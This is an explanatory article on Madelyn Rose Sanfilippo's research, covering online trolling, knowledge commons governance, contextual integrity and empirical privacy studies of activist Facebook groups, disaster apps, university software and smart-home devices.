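# Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo on AI governance, privacy and knowledge commons

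## Who is Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo, and what ideas does her work start from?

Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo is an information policy scholar at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She studies how people make rules for data and technology, and how others follow, bend or ignore them. Her subjects have included online trolls, mobile apps, school software, smart cities, misinformation and artificial intelligence. Her work, nearly all of it co-authored, draws on two bodies of theory that other scholars built. One is the study of knowledge commons, in which communities share and manage information under their own rules. That field grew out of political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries, forests and irrigation. The other is contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy.

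### Career

Sanfilippo earned her first degree at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, where she studied subjects including political science, Spanish and the environment. She then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in information science at Indiana University, Bloomington. She held postdoctoral posts at New York University's Information Law Institute and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and co-authored the 2017 report of AI Now, a research institute on the social effects of AI. In August 2020 she joined the Illinois information school as an assistant professor. In the school's announcement, *Sanfilippo to join iSchool faculty*, she said she wanted to understand "why governance often fails or leads to unexpected outcomes". She explained that this often requires comparing the text of laws with data on how information flows through a particular platform, and comparing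 both with interviews or surveys of its users.

She is now an associate professor and edits the book series Cambridge Studies on Governing Knowledge Commons, according to her University of Illinois School of Information Sciences profile, *Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo*. She is also an affiliate of the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre that Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded at Indiana in 1973. She still works with Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg, the law professors who extended Ostrom's approach to knowledge, and the four published *Governing the Digital Commons* together in 2026.

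### Trolls, and who enforces a community's rules

Much of her early research, with Pnina Fichman of Indiana University, was about online trolling. In their 2016 book, *Online Trolling and Its Perpetrators*, they defined trolling as repeated, disruptive and deviant online behaviour by one person toward other people or groups. They distinguished it from hacking and cyberbullying, and sorted trolls into types, including those who mock mourners on memorial pages and those who bait political opponents. They listed motives such as malevolence, enjoyment, ideology and social status. Steinhauer (2017) objected in a review that they had assigned nearly every motive to nearly every type, so the types explained little. She also thought that the harm trolls do far outweighs the good that Fichman and Sanfilippo credited to some of them.

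Two papers with Shengnan Yang followed in 2017. Both draw on the same two focus groups and four interviews with ten students, eight of them men, at a large public university in North America. The researchers showed the students printed screenshots of seven cases, from Amazon, Wikipedia, Facebook, Twitter and elsewhere, and asked what counted as trolling and what anyone should do about it.

In *Multidimensionality of online trolling behaviors*, Sanfilippo, Fichman and Yang (2017) studied the students' answers using formal concept analysis, a method for mapping which attributes occur together. The students cared about seven features of a post or comment: whether it was intentional, provocative, repeated, satirical or pseudo-sincere, whether it expressed a serious opinion, and whether the public shared that opinion. Only pseudo-sincerity, pretending to mean what one posts, was unique to trolling,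 since people who are not trolling can also be provocative. The motives the students mentioned were enjoyment, politics or ideology, and social reasons such as bonding with friends, and they gave little weight to psychological explanations. The resulting definition is much milder than the book's, because it leaves out deviance and allows for trolling that makes a serious political point through mockery.

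That matters for how communities respond to trolling, the subject of *Managing Online Trolling* (Sanfilippo, Yang and Fichman, 2017). The students thought the usual advice, to ignore trolls, was adequate for simple cases. Otherwise they favoured measures that fitted the platform and the offence, such as deleting posts, blocking accounts or exposing a troll's real name. For some trolling they wanted no penalty. In 2012, after Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, gave a speech about a restrictive abortion bill, commenters flooded his Facebook page with mock requests for advice on their reproductive health. Most of the students thought Perry had brought this on himself, and one advised him to apologise. Another would have deleted the comments but proposed no sanction against the people who wrote them. Sanfilippo and her co-authors warned that the students might have judged the case differently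 if the politics had been different.

Several of the students' stories were about who makes a community's rules and who enforces them. In the online game *League of Legends*, players could report one another after a match, and other players then judged the reports in a tribunal for small rewards. The student who described this system liked that it also compared each juror's judgements with the group's. The student thought it had made the game much better, but doubted it would work among children. In an online university course with about 150 students, participants posted under their own names, an honour code forbade trolling, and trolls lost marks, but some students trolled anyway. One participant recalled classmates advertising drugs in the comments.

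The students were less consistent about enforcement than about trolling. They worried that moderators who deleted posts would be censoring speech, yet they approved of unmasking, a punishment that any user can inflict without a hearing. Sanfilippo and colleagues acknowledged that interviews with ten people cannot show how common such opinions are, and they did not test whether any of the remedies work. But the interviews raised a puzzle about governance. A written code with a penalty had failed to restrain students whose names were visible, while players of a competitive game had apparently managed to police themselves.

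### Ostrom's commons

Ostrom had spent decades on a similar puzzle. In the story that economists and ecologists call the tragedy of the commons, herders share an open pasture. Each herder gains the full value of every sheep he adds, but they all share the damage from the extra grazing, so they all add sheep until the pasture is ruined. Scholars who accepted the story generally saw two solutions, dividing the pasture into private property or having the government control it.

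Ostrom and her collaborators studied real pastures, forests, irrigation systems and lobster fisheries, and found many whose users had made durable rules of their own. In her Nobel lecture of December 2009, which she revised for publication as *Beyond Markets and States*, she drew on large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world to challenge the presumption that governments always protect resources better than users do. She also reported that letting people talk to one another reduces overharvesting, contrary to what game theory predicts.

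To compare such cases, she and her colleagues developed the Institutional Analysis and Development framework. Its central unit is the action arena, a recurring situation in which members of a community trade, solve problems, quarrel or dominate one another. The resource, the community and the rules shape what happens there, and the outcomes can in turn change all three. Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg (2014), in *Governing Knowledge Commons*, illustrate this with lobster fishing. The fishery need not collapse as it does in the tragedy story, because lobsters reproduce, fishermen may be neighbours or relatives, and their rules are more elaborate than every man for himself. The tragedy story assumes that the resource only shrinks, that the fishermen are strangers, and that they have no other rule.

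The framework is a guide to what researchers should look at, and it yields no predictions by itself. For this reason, McGinnis (2020) distinguishes it in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* from theories, which propose causes, and from models, which specify how particular variables depend on one another under defined conditions.

Sanfilippo uses two of the Ostrom school's ideas throughout her later work. The first is the difference between rules-on-the-books, which are written in laws, policies and terms of service, and rules-in-use, which people actually follow. For example, a library may have a sign forbidding all food and drink. If the librarians allow covered coffee cups and send out only people with hot meals, the rule-in-use is "no hot meals", and a visitor would learn it by spending time in the library rather than by reading the sign. The honour code in the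 online course was also a rule-on-the-books.

The other idea is polycentric governance, in which several overlapping decision-making centres share authority. On the street in front of a school, for example, the city sets the parking rules, a separate school district decides when children arrive, a regional transit agency decides where the bus stops, and a parents' association may organise the crossing guards. None of them has authority over the others. McGinnis stresses that having many authorities is not enough to make such an arrangement work. Only a study of the particular case can show whether they adjust to one another, make agreements and settle their conflicts.

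### From lobsters to knowledge

Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg noticed that legal scholars tended to make the same argument about knowledge. Because anyone can copy an invention or a song, the scholars argued, creators may not recover their costs and may stop creating, so the state must either grant patents and copyrights or pay for the work itself. Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg thought this left out much of what people do. Local newspapers, for example, could not afford to cover all the news their readers wanted, and rivals could easily copy any story they did cover. The papers dealt with this through the Associated Press, a cooperative whose members shared their reports with one another.

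Ostrom's framework needed changes before it could fit such cases. Lobsters exist before anyone makes rules about them, whereas people have to create knowledge before they can share it, and often form a community to do so. One person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others, so overuse is seldom the problem. Knowledge also has no natural boundaries, as a lake does. Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017), in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, observe that people create its boundaries through secrecy, law or custom. And because a community's activity produces new knowledge, what happens in the action arena changes the resource directly.

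The outcome was the Governing Knowledge Commons (GKC) framework, a set of research questions for studying how communities govern shared knowledge. The questions cover what members pool and how they obtain it, who belongs and who decides, which informal norms apply and what sanctions follow a breach, and who benefits and who outside the community is harmed. Researchers use them to plan interviews and then organise their findings, which makes it possible to compare a study of astronomers with one of newspaper editors. A researcher applying them to the *League of Legends* tribunal would ask how players became jurors, what conduct they punished, and who had the power to change the system.

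Frischmann and colleagues use "commons" to mean a form of governance, though in everyday speech the word often suggests something free for all to take. Most of the commons they describe restrict somebody. Anyone can read Wikipedia, but its editors do not accept every change, its licence limits how others may reuse the text, and it has a procedure for disputes. Frischmann and colleagues call the site "open, but with limits". Fans of the Grateful Dead and similar bands could record and trade concerts, on the understanding that they would not interfere with the bands' own commercial recordings. Such limits often make the sharing possible, since few bands would tolerate tapers who competed with them.

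Success is even harder to judge for a knowledge commons than for a natural resource. A fishery that still has fish after a century has succeeded in at least one respect, but an encyclopaedia or a genome database has no comparable measure. Daniel Cole, a contributor to the 2014 volume, expected people to disagree about what success means for a knowledge commons. A researcher can use the GKC questions to describe how a community governs itself and still not know whether it does so well.

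### Privacy as appropriate flow

Nissenbaum's theory is openly evaluative. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. She rejects equating privacy with secrecy, because people constantly need to tell one another things and a flow is not wrong in itself. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or family life. A full description of a flow has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes).

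Medical records show why all five are necessary. Many people would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor but would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. This contrast comes from the *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research. The table compares these two flows with a third, in which a clinic gives the record to medical researchers.

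| Parameter | Referral | Sale | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Sender | Family doctor | Family doctor | Family doctor |
| Recipient | Specialist | Marketing company | University researchers |
| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For money, without the patient's knowledge | With consent, for study of the disease |

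The diagnosis is equally sensitive in every column, so a rule that sorted information into "private" and "public" could not tell the columns apart.

Nissenbaum evaluates a new practice in three steps. The first is to compare the new flow of information with the established norms of the context. A breach of those norms counts provisionally against the practice. The second is to consider the practice's effects on general moral and political values, such as autonomy and freedom. The third is to judge whether the practice serves the purposes of the context.

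Suppose the established norm is that a doctor shares a patient's record to refer her for treatment. Selling the record to a company breaches that norm, because both the recipient and the transmission principle have changed. The sale also damages the patient's autonomy, since the company can use her illness to influence her without her knowing how it found out. And it works against the purposes of healthcare, because patients who expect their doctors to sell what they hear will keep symptoms to themselves. So the provisional objection to the sale stands. Giving the record to researchers also departs from the norm, because they are not treating the patient. But if she consents, her autonomy is protected, and the study may help cure the disease, which is one of the purposes of medicine. In that case the objection fails and the norm should change.

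Consent helps in the research case but does not settle it. Under the "notice and choice" approach common on websites, a company respects privacy if it informs people and lets them refuse, whatever it then does with the data. Nissenbaum holds that the substance of the data flow also matters, so a signature on a clinic's form would not by itself make the sale appropriate.

She acknowledges that the theory has difficulty with some kinds of data. Machine learning systems can infer sensitive facts from data that looked harmless, and norms suited to the original data may not be adequate for the inference. Mouse clicks, motion detector signals and bare GPS coordinates are harder still because they have no evident meaning. Nobody can say what type of information they are, so privacy norms do not apply to them.

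The third step also assumes some agreement about what a context is for. Nissenbaum concedes that people often disagree about this, for instance over whether prevention matters more than cure, or whether doctors should steer their patients or defer to them. A hospital board, a patients' group and a legislature could each apply her test to the same medical database and reach different answers. Which of them should decide is a question about governance, and Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg used that question to join the two theories in 2018.

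## Why does she describe privacy as a matter of community governance?

*Privacy as Commons* (Frischmann, Sanfilippo and Strandburg, 2018) begins with Nissenbaum's definition of privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Under this definition, privacy and a commons both combine sharing with limits, although one sounds closed and the other open. Patients may tell a research group about their illness because they trust it to keep their records from employers and advertisers. Without such limits, they would keep quiet or, if they had to disclose their illness, other people might use the information to harm them.

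Sanfilippo and her co-authors also ask where the limits on information flows come from. Nissenbaum compares a flow with the norms of its context, but she largely takes the origins of those norms as given. Her theory doesn't cover how a hospital came to have its rules about records or who had a say in them. Ostrom's approach can fill this gap because it treats people as members of a community that makes at least some of its own rules. A transmission principle such as "in confidence, for treatment" is then one of the community's rules-in-use, and a researcher can ask who chose it, who can change it and whether anyone obeys it.

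The authors conclude that a good privacy rule needs more than suitable content. It also needs procedural legitimacy, meaning that the people it affects can accept the process that produced it. They ask three things about that process:

- Do the community's members regard its way of making rules as legitimate?
- Do its rules take adequate account of the outsiders they affect?
- Do the laws and other outside rules that bind the community respond to its members' interests?

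These questions can have different answers in a single case, as the same three authors show in *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance*, the concluding chapter of a book they edited in 2021. Some early medical research consortia consisted entirely of physicians and researchers, who pooled information about patients. The members may have been content with their rules, but the patients were outsiders, and critics complained that the consortia neglected patients' interests. In response, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) imposed a rule from outside, requiring the Rare Disease Clinical Research Network to include patient representatives in its governance to receive NIH funding. Asking each patient for consent would not have had the same effect, because consent lets patients accept or refuse the terms but not help write them.

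The authors think the approach is most useful where contexts overlap or people disagree about values. A school nurse's records, for instance, fall under the norms of both education and healthcare. Teachers and nurses who can't agree on which norms should take priority may still agree on a fair way to decide.

### The grammar of a privacy rule

To compare how communities govern information, the authors classified what they found using the institutional grammar that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. In this grammar, an institution is a way of governing behaviour, not an organisation, and it can be a strategy, a norm or a rule. A strategy describes who does what, and under what conditions. A norm adds a modal word such as "may", "must" or "cannot". A rule also has a sanction for people who do not comply.

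The grammar and contextual integrity each specify details that the other leaves vague. Contextual integrity separates the sender, recipient, subject and information type, which the grammar groups together as attributes. The grammar divides the terms of a flow into aim, condition, modality and consequence, while contextual integrity puts them all under the transmission principle. *GKC‐CI* (Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe, 2022) presents the combination as a single framework for studying privacy norms and information governance.

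Suppose a voice assistant uses recordings of its users to target advertisements at those who do not pay for an ad-free subscription. The combined framework divides this practice into eight parts.

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Sender | The voice assistant |
| Recipient | Not stated |
| Subject | The users |
| Information type | Audio recordings |
| Aim | To personalise advertisements |
| Condition | When a user does not pay for the ad-free version |
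| Modality | None |
| Consequence | None |

So far this is a strategy. If the company writes that it "may" use the recordings in this way, the strategy becomes a norm. If it writes that users who do not pay must allow this or lose the service, the norm becomes a rule. The table also shows that the recipient of the recordings is unspecified. A user could reasonably accept the manufacturer keeping them but object to advertisers receiving them.

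"Norm" has a narrower meaning here than it has for Nissenbaum. Her norms are the established expectations of a social context. In the grammatical sense, a company can create a norm by putting "may" in its privacy policy, even if every user objects. The labels classify the company's statements but don't establish whether the information flow is appropriate.

Chanenson, Pickering and Apthorpe (2023) had two research assistants label 16 privacy policies by hand for *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations*, which took a semester. They then trained 50 language models to do the labelling. The best model reproduced the human labels exactly about 91% of the time, at an average cost of less than 50 cents per policy, and they ran it on 456 policies. This makes it practical to compare rules-on-the-books across an industry or over many years,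 but researchers still have to watch people or talk to them to find the rules-in-use.

### Fourteen communities

*Privacy as Commons* tried out its approach on 14 published case studies, most of them by other researchers. All the studies applied Ostrom's framework or the GKC framework, and all involved personal information of some kind. The cases included tissue banks, early aviation clubs, nineteenth-century newspaper editors and the US Congress. The paper used the grammar to sort each community's institutions, and a taxonomy by the legal scholar Daniel Solove to sort the community's privacy concerns. Solove's taxonomy covers the collection, processing and dissemination of information, as well as invasions such as interference in a person's decisions. The paper found three patterns, which differed mainly in where the rules came from.

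They called two of the cases public-driven, because anyone could contribute and the rules developed as people took part. One was Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies in telescope images. The organisers ask volunteers what name they want to be credited under, which need not be their username. The project bars commercial use of the research papers in its archive. The consortium that runs it can grant exceptions, but contributors strongly oppose them, so the rule-in-use is stricter than the rule-on-the-books. The authors warn that exceptions could drive away the volunteers the project depends on.

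Ten cases were member-driven, meaning a more limited group shaped its own rules. In the Patient Innovation Project, patients and their unpaid carers use a website to share treatments and devices they have invented. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover them because they disclose the information themselves. Physicians moderate the website, which restricts what people can post. Some groups of patients have nonetheless arranged to share their data with drug companies, hoping for faster progress on treatments. This sharing looks like a breach by the usual norms of healthcare, even though the patients chose it.

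Congress was also member-driven, and outsiders were worse off there. Legislators keep some of their dealings with experts and advocates out of public view, which can help them get frank advice but prevents voters from seeing who influenced a law. This information is mostly opinions and contacts, which people seldom think of as sensitive. The authors argue that both what counts as personal information and what counts as an appropriate flow depend on the situation.

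Funders and governments largely imposed the rules in the last two cases, which were collections of genomic and other biomedical data. Researchers with public funding must contribute their data to genome commons, the NIH forbids anyone to identify individuals from it, and people who misuse it can lose their membership. In the other two patterns, the authors often found participants working around rules they disliked. They found hardly any workarounds here, which they attribute to the rigidity of the arrangements.

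The evidence for that contrast is suggestive but thin. Only two cases support the imposed pattern, and both come from biomedicine. The authors also relied on observations from the original studies, whose researchers had not set out to study privacy, so an unrecorded workaround would look the same as one that never happened. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaned towards successful commons and that the original GKC questions did not directly address legitimacy, so the cases probably understate how often people contest the rules. They added questions about legitimacy to the framework for later studies.

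### Voice and exit

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg collected nine new case studies and a reprint of the 2018 article in *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons* (2021). In the concluding chapter, they revised the three patterns, borrowing the terms "voice" and "exit" from the economist Albert Hirschman. Governance is voice-shaped if participants help make the rules. It is exit-shaped if they have no direct say but can easily leave, so the rule-makers have to keep them reasonably happy. It is imposed if they have neither option. The old term "public-driven" was ambiguous because a project may let anyone contribute without letting the public see what it collects.

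One of the new cases was Woebot, a mental health chatbot. Its users had no control over its design or how its makers used their data. But they appeared to have other treatments available, and the makers seemed to have openly committed to using the data only for research and improving the chatbot. Sanfilippo and colleagues therefore classified its governance as exit-shaped. The governance would become imposed if insurers began to require people to use the chatbot. It might also become imposed if a new owner used the data for advertising and users did not understand this, since people cannot meaningfully choose to accept something they do not know about.

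A community can also give its members a voice while denying one to the people whose information it uses. At universities, administrators pool data about students for institutional research and largely write the rules for using it. Voice shapes this governance, but the voice is the administrators'. Imposed governance is also not always worse for the people concerned. The NIH imposed its condition on medical researchers, and patients gained a voice as a result.

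The scheme's weak point is the distinction between exit-shaped and imposed governance, which depends on whether participation is "meaningfully voluntary". The authors admit in a footnote that this idea may be as flawed as informed consent, because companies can manipulate people's preferences and beliefs through product design. Some cases are also hard to classify. The genome commons count as imposed, for example, but contributors have sometimes left a commons whose rules they thought illegitimate and joined another.

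### Activists on Facebook

The original 14 studies were not about privacy, so a study designed for the purpose was a better test of the approach. In *Privacy Governing Knowledge in Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism*, Sanfilippo and Strandburg (2021) examined 21 groups from three movements that opposed the Trump administration in early 2017. Seven belonged to the Women's March, six to the March for Science, and eight to the Day Without Immigrants, when immigrants and their supporters stayed away from work and shops to show immigrants' importance to the economy. The researchers collected 494,911 posts, conducted 24 interviews, mostly with organisers, and received 30 survey responses.

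The movements had different ideas of an appropriate flow even for the same kind of information. March for Science groups readily shared their members' contact details with established scientific organisations. The New York City Women's March refused to share such details even with its allies. After the march, it asked people whether they still wanted to receive emails, then destroyed the original database. The Day Without Immigrants groups mostly avoided public ties with other organisations to keep outsiders from learning who was involved. One organiser who had worked on both the Women's March and the March for Science explained the difference as "an issue of trust in the powers that be", which respected scientists had more of than people with a history of suffering discrimination.

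Many of the rules were unwritten. Organisers in 19 of the 21 groups said it was an important norm not to share a photograph of an event without the permission of everyone in it. Only nine groups mentioned this in their FAQs, and none stated it clearly as a rule on its public page. Someone who studied only the written rules would have missed it in most of the groups. A well-meaning newcomer might miss it too, and some participants were frustrated when moderators deleted their posts for breaking rules they had never seen.

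Immigrants' groups faced the greatest risk from careless posts. They told members not to reveal anyone's immigration status, and moderators deleted posts that did. Relatives with secure legal status often organised publicly on behalf of those without it. The chapter version of the study, *Public Facebook Groups for Political Activism*, describes how one student group changed its plans after a critic pointed out that a walkout by undocumented students would give the authorities a list of them. The group invited friends and supporters to stay away too, so that an absence would no longer reveal that a student was undocumented.

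The groups also had to work within Facebook's own rules. If an individual rather than an organisation had created the event page for a march, Facebook did not let the group add enough organisers to run it, and the group could not move its followers to a new page. Some organisers got around this by sharing passwords. They had no way, however, to fully erase posts that moderators deleted to enforce a group rule. Of 4,352 posts from the Day Without Immigrants groups, 406 no longer had any text, but anyone could still download their timestamps and identification numbers. The researchers could sometimes work out what a deleted post had been about by reading the surviving replies.

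Organisers worried about what Facebook might pass to immigration officers, and many doubted that it would follow its own policies. Most still thought they had no real alternative, because Facebook was where they could reach people. In the 2021 book's terms, governance was "voice-shaped" among the groups' active members and "imposed" by Facebook. People who joined late often had to accept the groups' existing rules.

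The study is convincing about how these rules worked, but less so about how privacy affected participation. Facebook sign-ups equalled 16% of estimated attendance for the Day Without Immigrants, 25% for the Women's March and 30% for the March for Science. The researchers suggest that immigrants and their supporters were more afraid of leaving a public trail. That is plausible, but these supporters also signed up at a lower rate on EventBrite, a ticketing site where registrations were not public and people could give false names. For both the Day Without Immigrants and the Women's March, Facebook sign-ups were about half the number on EventBrite. The figures therefore do not show that immigrants' supporters avoided Facebook in particular. They may have been wary of all registration, or less formally organised.

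The people with most at stake are also largely missing from the evidence. Only one of the 30 survey responses came from the Day Without Immigrants, while 27 came from the March for Science. The researchers recruited people through the groups' Facebook pages, which many undocumented immigrants avoided for the reasons the study describes. Sanfilippo and Strandburg did not treat the survey as representative, and they found no major complaints about the organisers' legitimacy apart from public criticism of the national Women's March for its leaders' lack of diversity. But people who had stayed away out of fear or disagreement would have been hard to find through those pages.

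### Is a company's data really a commons?

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Madison, Frischmann and colleagues, 2022), which Sanfilippo co-wrote, defines a commons as a form of governance, not a resource. By this definition, data can be governed as a commons whoever owns it, as long as a group of people share it under rules they have established, formally or informally. This suggests a reply to the objection that it may seem odd to speak of a commons when a company owns the data, writes the terms and can change them at will.

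This reply works well for the activists, who shared stories and photographs under their own rules even though a company owned the platform. It works less well for the data that Facebook collects about the same people to target advertisements, because users supply this data but do not manage it together. Sanfilippo and her co-authors would call this imposed commons governance, and the label usefully draws attention to the users' lack of power. But it also stretches the word "commons" to cover both a community that governs itself and a company that governs its customers, and the idea was attractive because it distinguished between the two.

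A more serious limit is that the combined framework, like the GKC questions alone, does not settle how people should govern information. *Privacy as Commons* conceded this in 2018, and in 2022 Madison and colleagues still called normative analysis the least developed part of the field. Procedural legitimacy is part of the answer, since it gives people a reason to object to a rule made without those it affects. But a fair vote can still produce a rule that endangers a minority. People also have to decide who counts as affected before they can vote, and they may disagree about that as much as about the rule.

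Researchers applying contextual integrity to newer technology still face the question of who decides. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what people type or upload when they use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. More than three-quarters proposed a method meant for every use. The researchers also examined 11 publicly available privacy tools, all designed for general chatbot use. They argue that no single tool can suit everybody, and that developers should build and test protections for particular contexts.

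Somebody then has to decide what each context allows. In one of their examples, an employee uses her company's AI assistant to work on confidential documents. The privacy tool treats the company's own computers as trusted and the outside language model as untrusted. That boundary makes sense if the danger is a leak to the model's provider. But if the documents include a colleague's medical records, the colleague may be more worried about the managers, who are on the trusted side. Darakhshan Mir, a computer scientist who contributed to the 2021 book, proposes in *Designing for the Privacy Commons* that the people affected should help write such norms while a system is still being designed. In this case, the colleague would have a say in where the company draws the boundary.

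## What do her studies of apps, homes and cities show about rules and practice?

The activists on Facebook mostly followed unwritten rules, but in her studies of technology Sanfilippo has often found written rules that the organisations responsible for them do not follow. In March 2019, for example, it emerged that FEMA, the US disaster relief agency, had violated federal law by giving a contractor for its temporary shelter programme too much information about 2.3 million disaster survivors. The contractor needed 13 items about each person, but FEMA sent 20 more, including bank details.

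### Disaster apps

In *Disaster privacy/privacy disaster* (2020), Sanfilippo, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues examined the privacy of people who install disaster apps. People tend to think it more appropriate to share personal information in an emergency, and the researchers worried that app makers could exploit this. They tested 15 Android apps that news articles and app stores recommended for hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. The makers included FEMA, the American Red Cross, weather companies, and independent developers who presented their apps as government services.

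The researchers first broke down the apps' privacy policies and the relevant federal rules into the parts of an information flow. They then ran each app on a modified version of Android, which logged every time the app accessed sensitive data and intercepted everything it transmitted, including encrypted traffic. They knew what personal data the test phones held, so they could recognise it in the transmissions. Finally, they tried every location setting by hand to check complaints in user reviews.

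Thirteen of the 15 apps collected the phone's location as soon as the researchers opened them. Some of the makers had written that they "might" use location under certain conditions, but their apps collected it by default before those conditions arose. The paper's abstract gives the number as 12, probably left over from a conference version that covered 14 apps (Sanfilippo, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2019). The app they added later also collected location, which would explain the change from 12 to 13.

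Six of the 13 apps, including FEMA's, did not transmit location data. The other seven sent it to 42 recipients, on terms mostly unrelated to disaster relief. The two Red Cross apps sent it to Flickr, a photo-sharing website. The Red Cross mentioned neither Flickr nor location data in its privacy policy, so users could not have learned about this by reading it.

Turning location off did not always stop apps from using it. Two apps from the same developer, My Hurricane Tracker and My Earthquake Alerts, kept tracking the phone in real time, and five others kept using the last location they had recorded. When the researchers typed a place into the Weather Channel's app, the location also changed in four other apps, including both Red Cross apps.

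Most of the makers also left it unclear when they would stop keeping the data. Only one, which had to comply with European data protection law, explained this clearly. The Red Cross's Safe and Well service let people tell their families that they had survived. In June 2019, the researchers checked it using ten invented people they had registered during Hurricanes Florence and Michael the year before. Anyone with a person's name and phone number or home address could still look up those who had kept the app. For those who had deleted the app, the home address remained. Hardly anyone had decided when the emergency was over, which somebody has to do if the emergency is what makes a flow of information appropriate.

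The researchers sorted the apps by whether they complied with exogenous rules, imposed from outside, and endogenous rules, in this case the makers' own privacy policies.

| | Complied with federal rules, or exempt | Conflicted with federal guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to its own policy | 3 apps, including FEMA's | 4 apps, including Global Storms |
| Broke its own policy | 6 apps, including My Hurricane Tracker | 2 apps, both from the Red Cross |

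The Red Cross apps are the clearest failures. FEMA limits what trusted partners such as the Red Cross may pass on, and Flickr was not a partner. The top right-hand group is more debatable. FEMA's guidelines bound neither the independent developer of Global Storms nor the developer of My Hurricane Tracker, but the researchers held Global Storms to them because it presented itself as a government service. It had been called NOAA Now, after the federal agency that runs the National Weather Service, until complaints about deception led app stores to remove it temporarily. Applying the guidelines to it is fair if users were misled, but the researchers did not ask any users and left their expectations to future work. They also put one app in this group while writing elsewhere that it broke its own policy.

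The intercepted traffic is still strong evidence because it shows what the apps did, whatever anyone claimed. It applies to the versions the researchers tested in 2018 and 2019, and mainly to location, which they chose to focus on.

### Pandemic technology and university software

Covid-19 raised similar questions on a much larger scale. Rosenberger, Shvartzshnaider and Sanfilippo (2021), in *Digital Contact Tracing in the EU*, examined the governance of apps that warned people they had been near someone infected, as part of a broader study of such apps worldwide. Sanfilippo and Liu (2023), in *Governing Privacy as Contexts Overlap during Crisis*, observed that governance often lagged behind the technology people adopted for social distancing. When a bedroom suddenly became a classroom, for instance, it was unclear whether the norms of home or school should apply to what the camera picked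 up.

The move to online classes also drew attention to learning management systems, the websites where universities post course materials and collect assignments. Outside companies supply many add-ons for these systems, such as tools that check for plagiarism or monitor students during exams. In *Privacy Governance Not Included* (2023), Sanfilippo, Apthorpe and colleagues reviewed public documents from 112 universities in the United States and Canada, sent a questionnaire to IT professionals at seven, and interviewed 25 people responsible for data at 14. The universities offered an average of 54 add-ons each.

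Most of the universities required staff to request a new tool so that the university could review it. But two of the seven IT professionals said that instructors could connect some tools to their own courses without this review. Neither an instructor who does this nor the company that receives the students' data breaks a rule, because the university's rule covers only one of the ways data can leave. This differs from the Red Cross case, in which the organization ignored a rule that applied to it.

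The formal reviews had gaps too. Three of the seven universities used a standard vendor questionnaire that focused on security, and only two of the 13 questions in its documentation section concerned privacy. A company could keep students' data safe from hackers and still use it in ways students would find inappropriate. The University of Waterloo was unusual in asking instructors to tell students about new data practices and give them a chance to opt out.

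### Smart homes

Students have little choice about the software their university uses, but people who buy a smart television or a voice assistant have more choice. Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe asked people how they would use that choice in a survey published in the 2021 book on privacy. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 284 gave usable responses. About three-quarters of these respondents owned more than one smart device, 64% owned a smart television, and 55% owned a voice assistant.

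The first part of the survey described a smart television that tracked what its owner watched and whose data went to an advertiser. Later questions added complications, such as an expert opinion from a software engineer. When asked about sharing with third parties, 73% of respondents said they would change their behaviour. More than 80% said they would look for a work-around, and 32% would do so however difficult it was. They suggested deleting cookies, disconnecting the television from the internet, or selling it to "get a plain TV". In the Ostrom school's terms, they were proposing to replace the manufacturer's rules-on-the-books with rules-in-use.

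The second part used vignettes, short descriptions of a situation for people to judge. A vignette might describe a television that may send its owner's viewing habits to the manufacturer. The survey software assembled each one from randomly chosen senders, subjects, types of information and recipients. Each respondent rated three vignettes on a six-point scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", and indicated how additions to each, such as the owner's consent or an advertising purpose, would change their judgement. Random assembly lets researchers estimate, for example, how much the recipient matters by comparing the average ratings of vignettes with different recipients, without asking people to explain their reasoning.

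Respondents judged data flows more favourably when the company asked for consent, and less favourably when the purpose was advertising. They objected more when a "third party" received the data than when the manufacturer did or when the vignette named no recipient. Leaving out the purpose also tended to improve their opinion. The researchers suspect that people fill in a missing recipient with one they find acceptable. If so, users may not punish incomplete privacy policies, and a company may gain by being vague.

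The results on anonymity are harder to interpret. In the first part, 55% of respondents said they would not change their behaviour just because the company had anonymised the data. The researchers concluded that anonymity did little to make a flow acceptable. However, people who had never worried about the data would also have no reason to change their behaviour. In the vignettes, anonymity was among the conditions that improved people's ratings. The survey supports a weaker conclusion, that anonymity reassures some people but often not enough to change what they say they would do.

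The researchers also compared people's attitudes in the first part with their ratings in the second, and described three groups:

- People with positive perceptions were mostly unconcerned about data passing between their devices, or at least about third parties receiving it. They tended to emphasise consent and the benefits of personalised advertising.
- People with neutral perceptions were concerned about privacy but had embraced smart devices. They generally trusted large manufacturers and regarded advertising as a normal commercial exchange.
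- People with negative perceptions were concerned about privacy and either had not embraced smart devices or objected to sharing with third parties. They found it invasive when one device used information from another.

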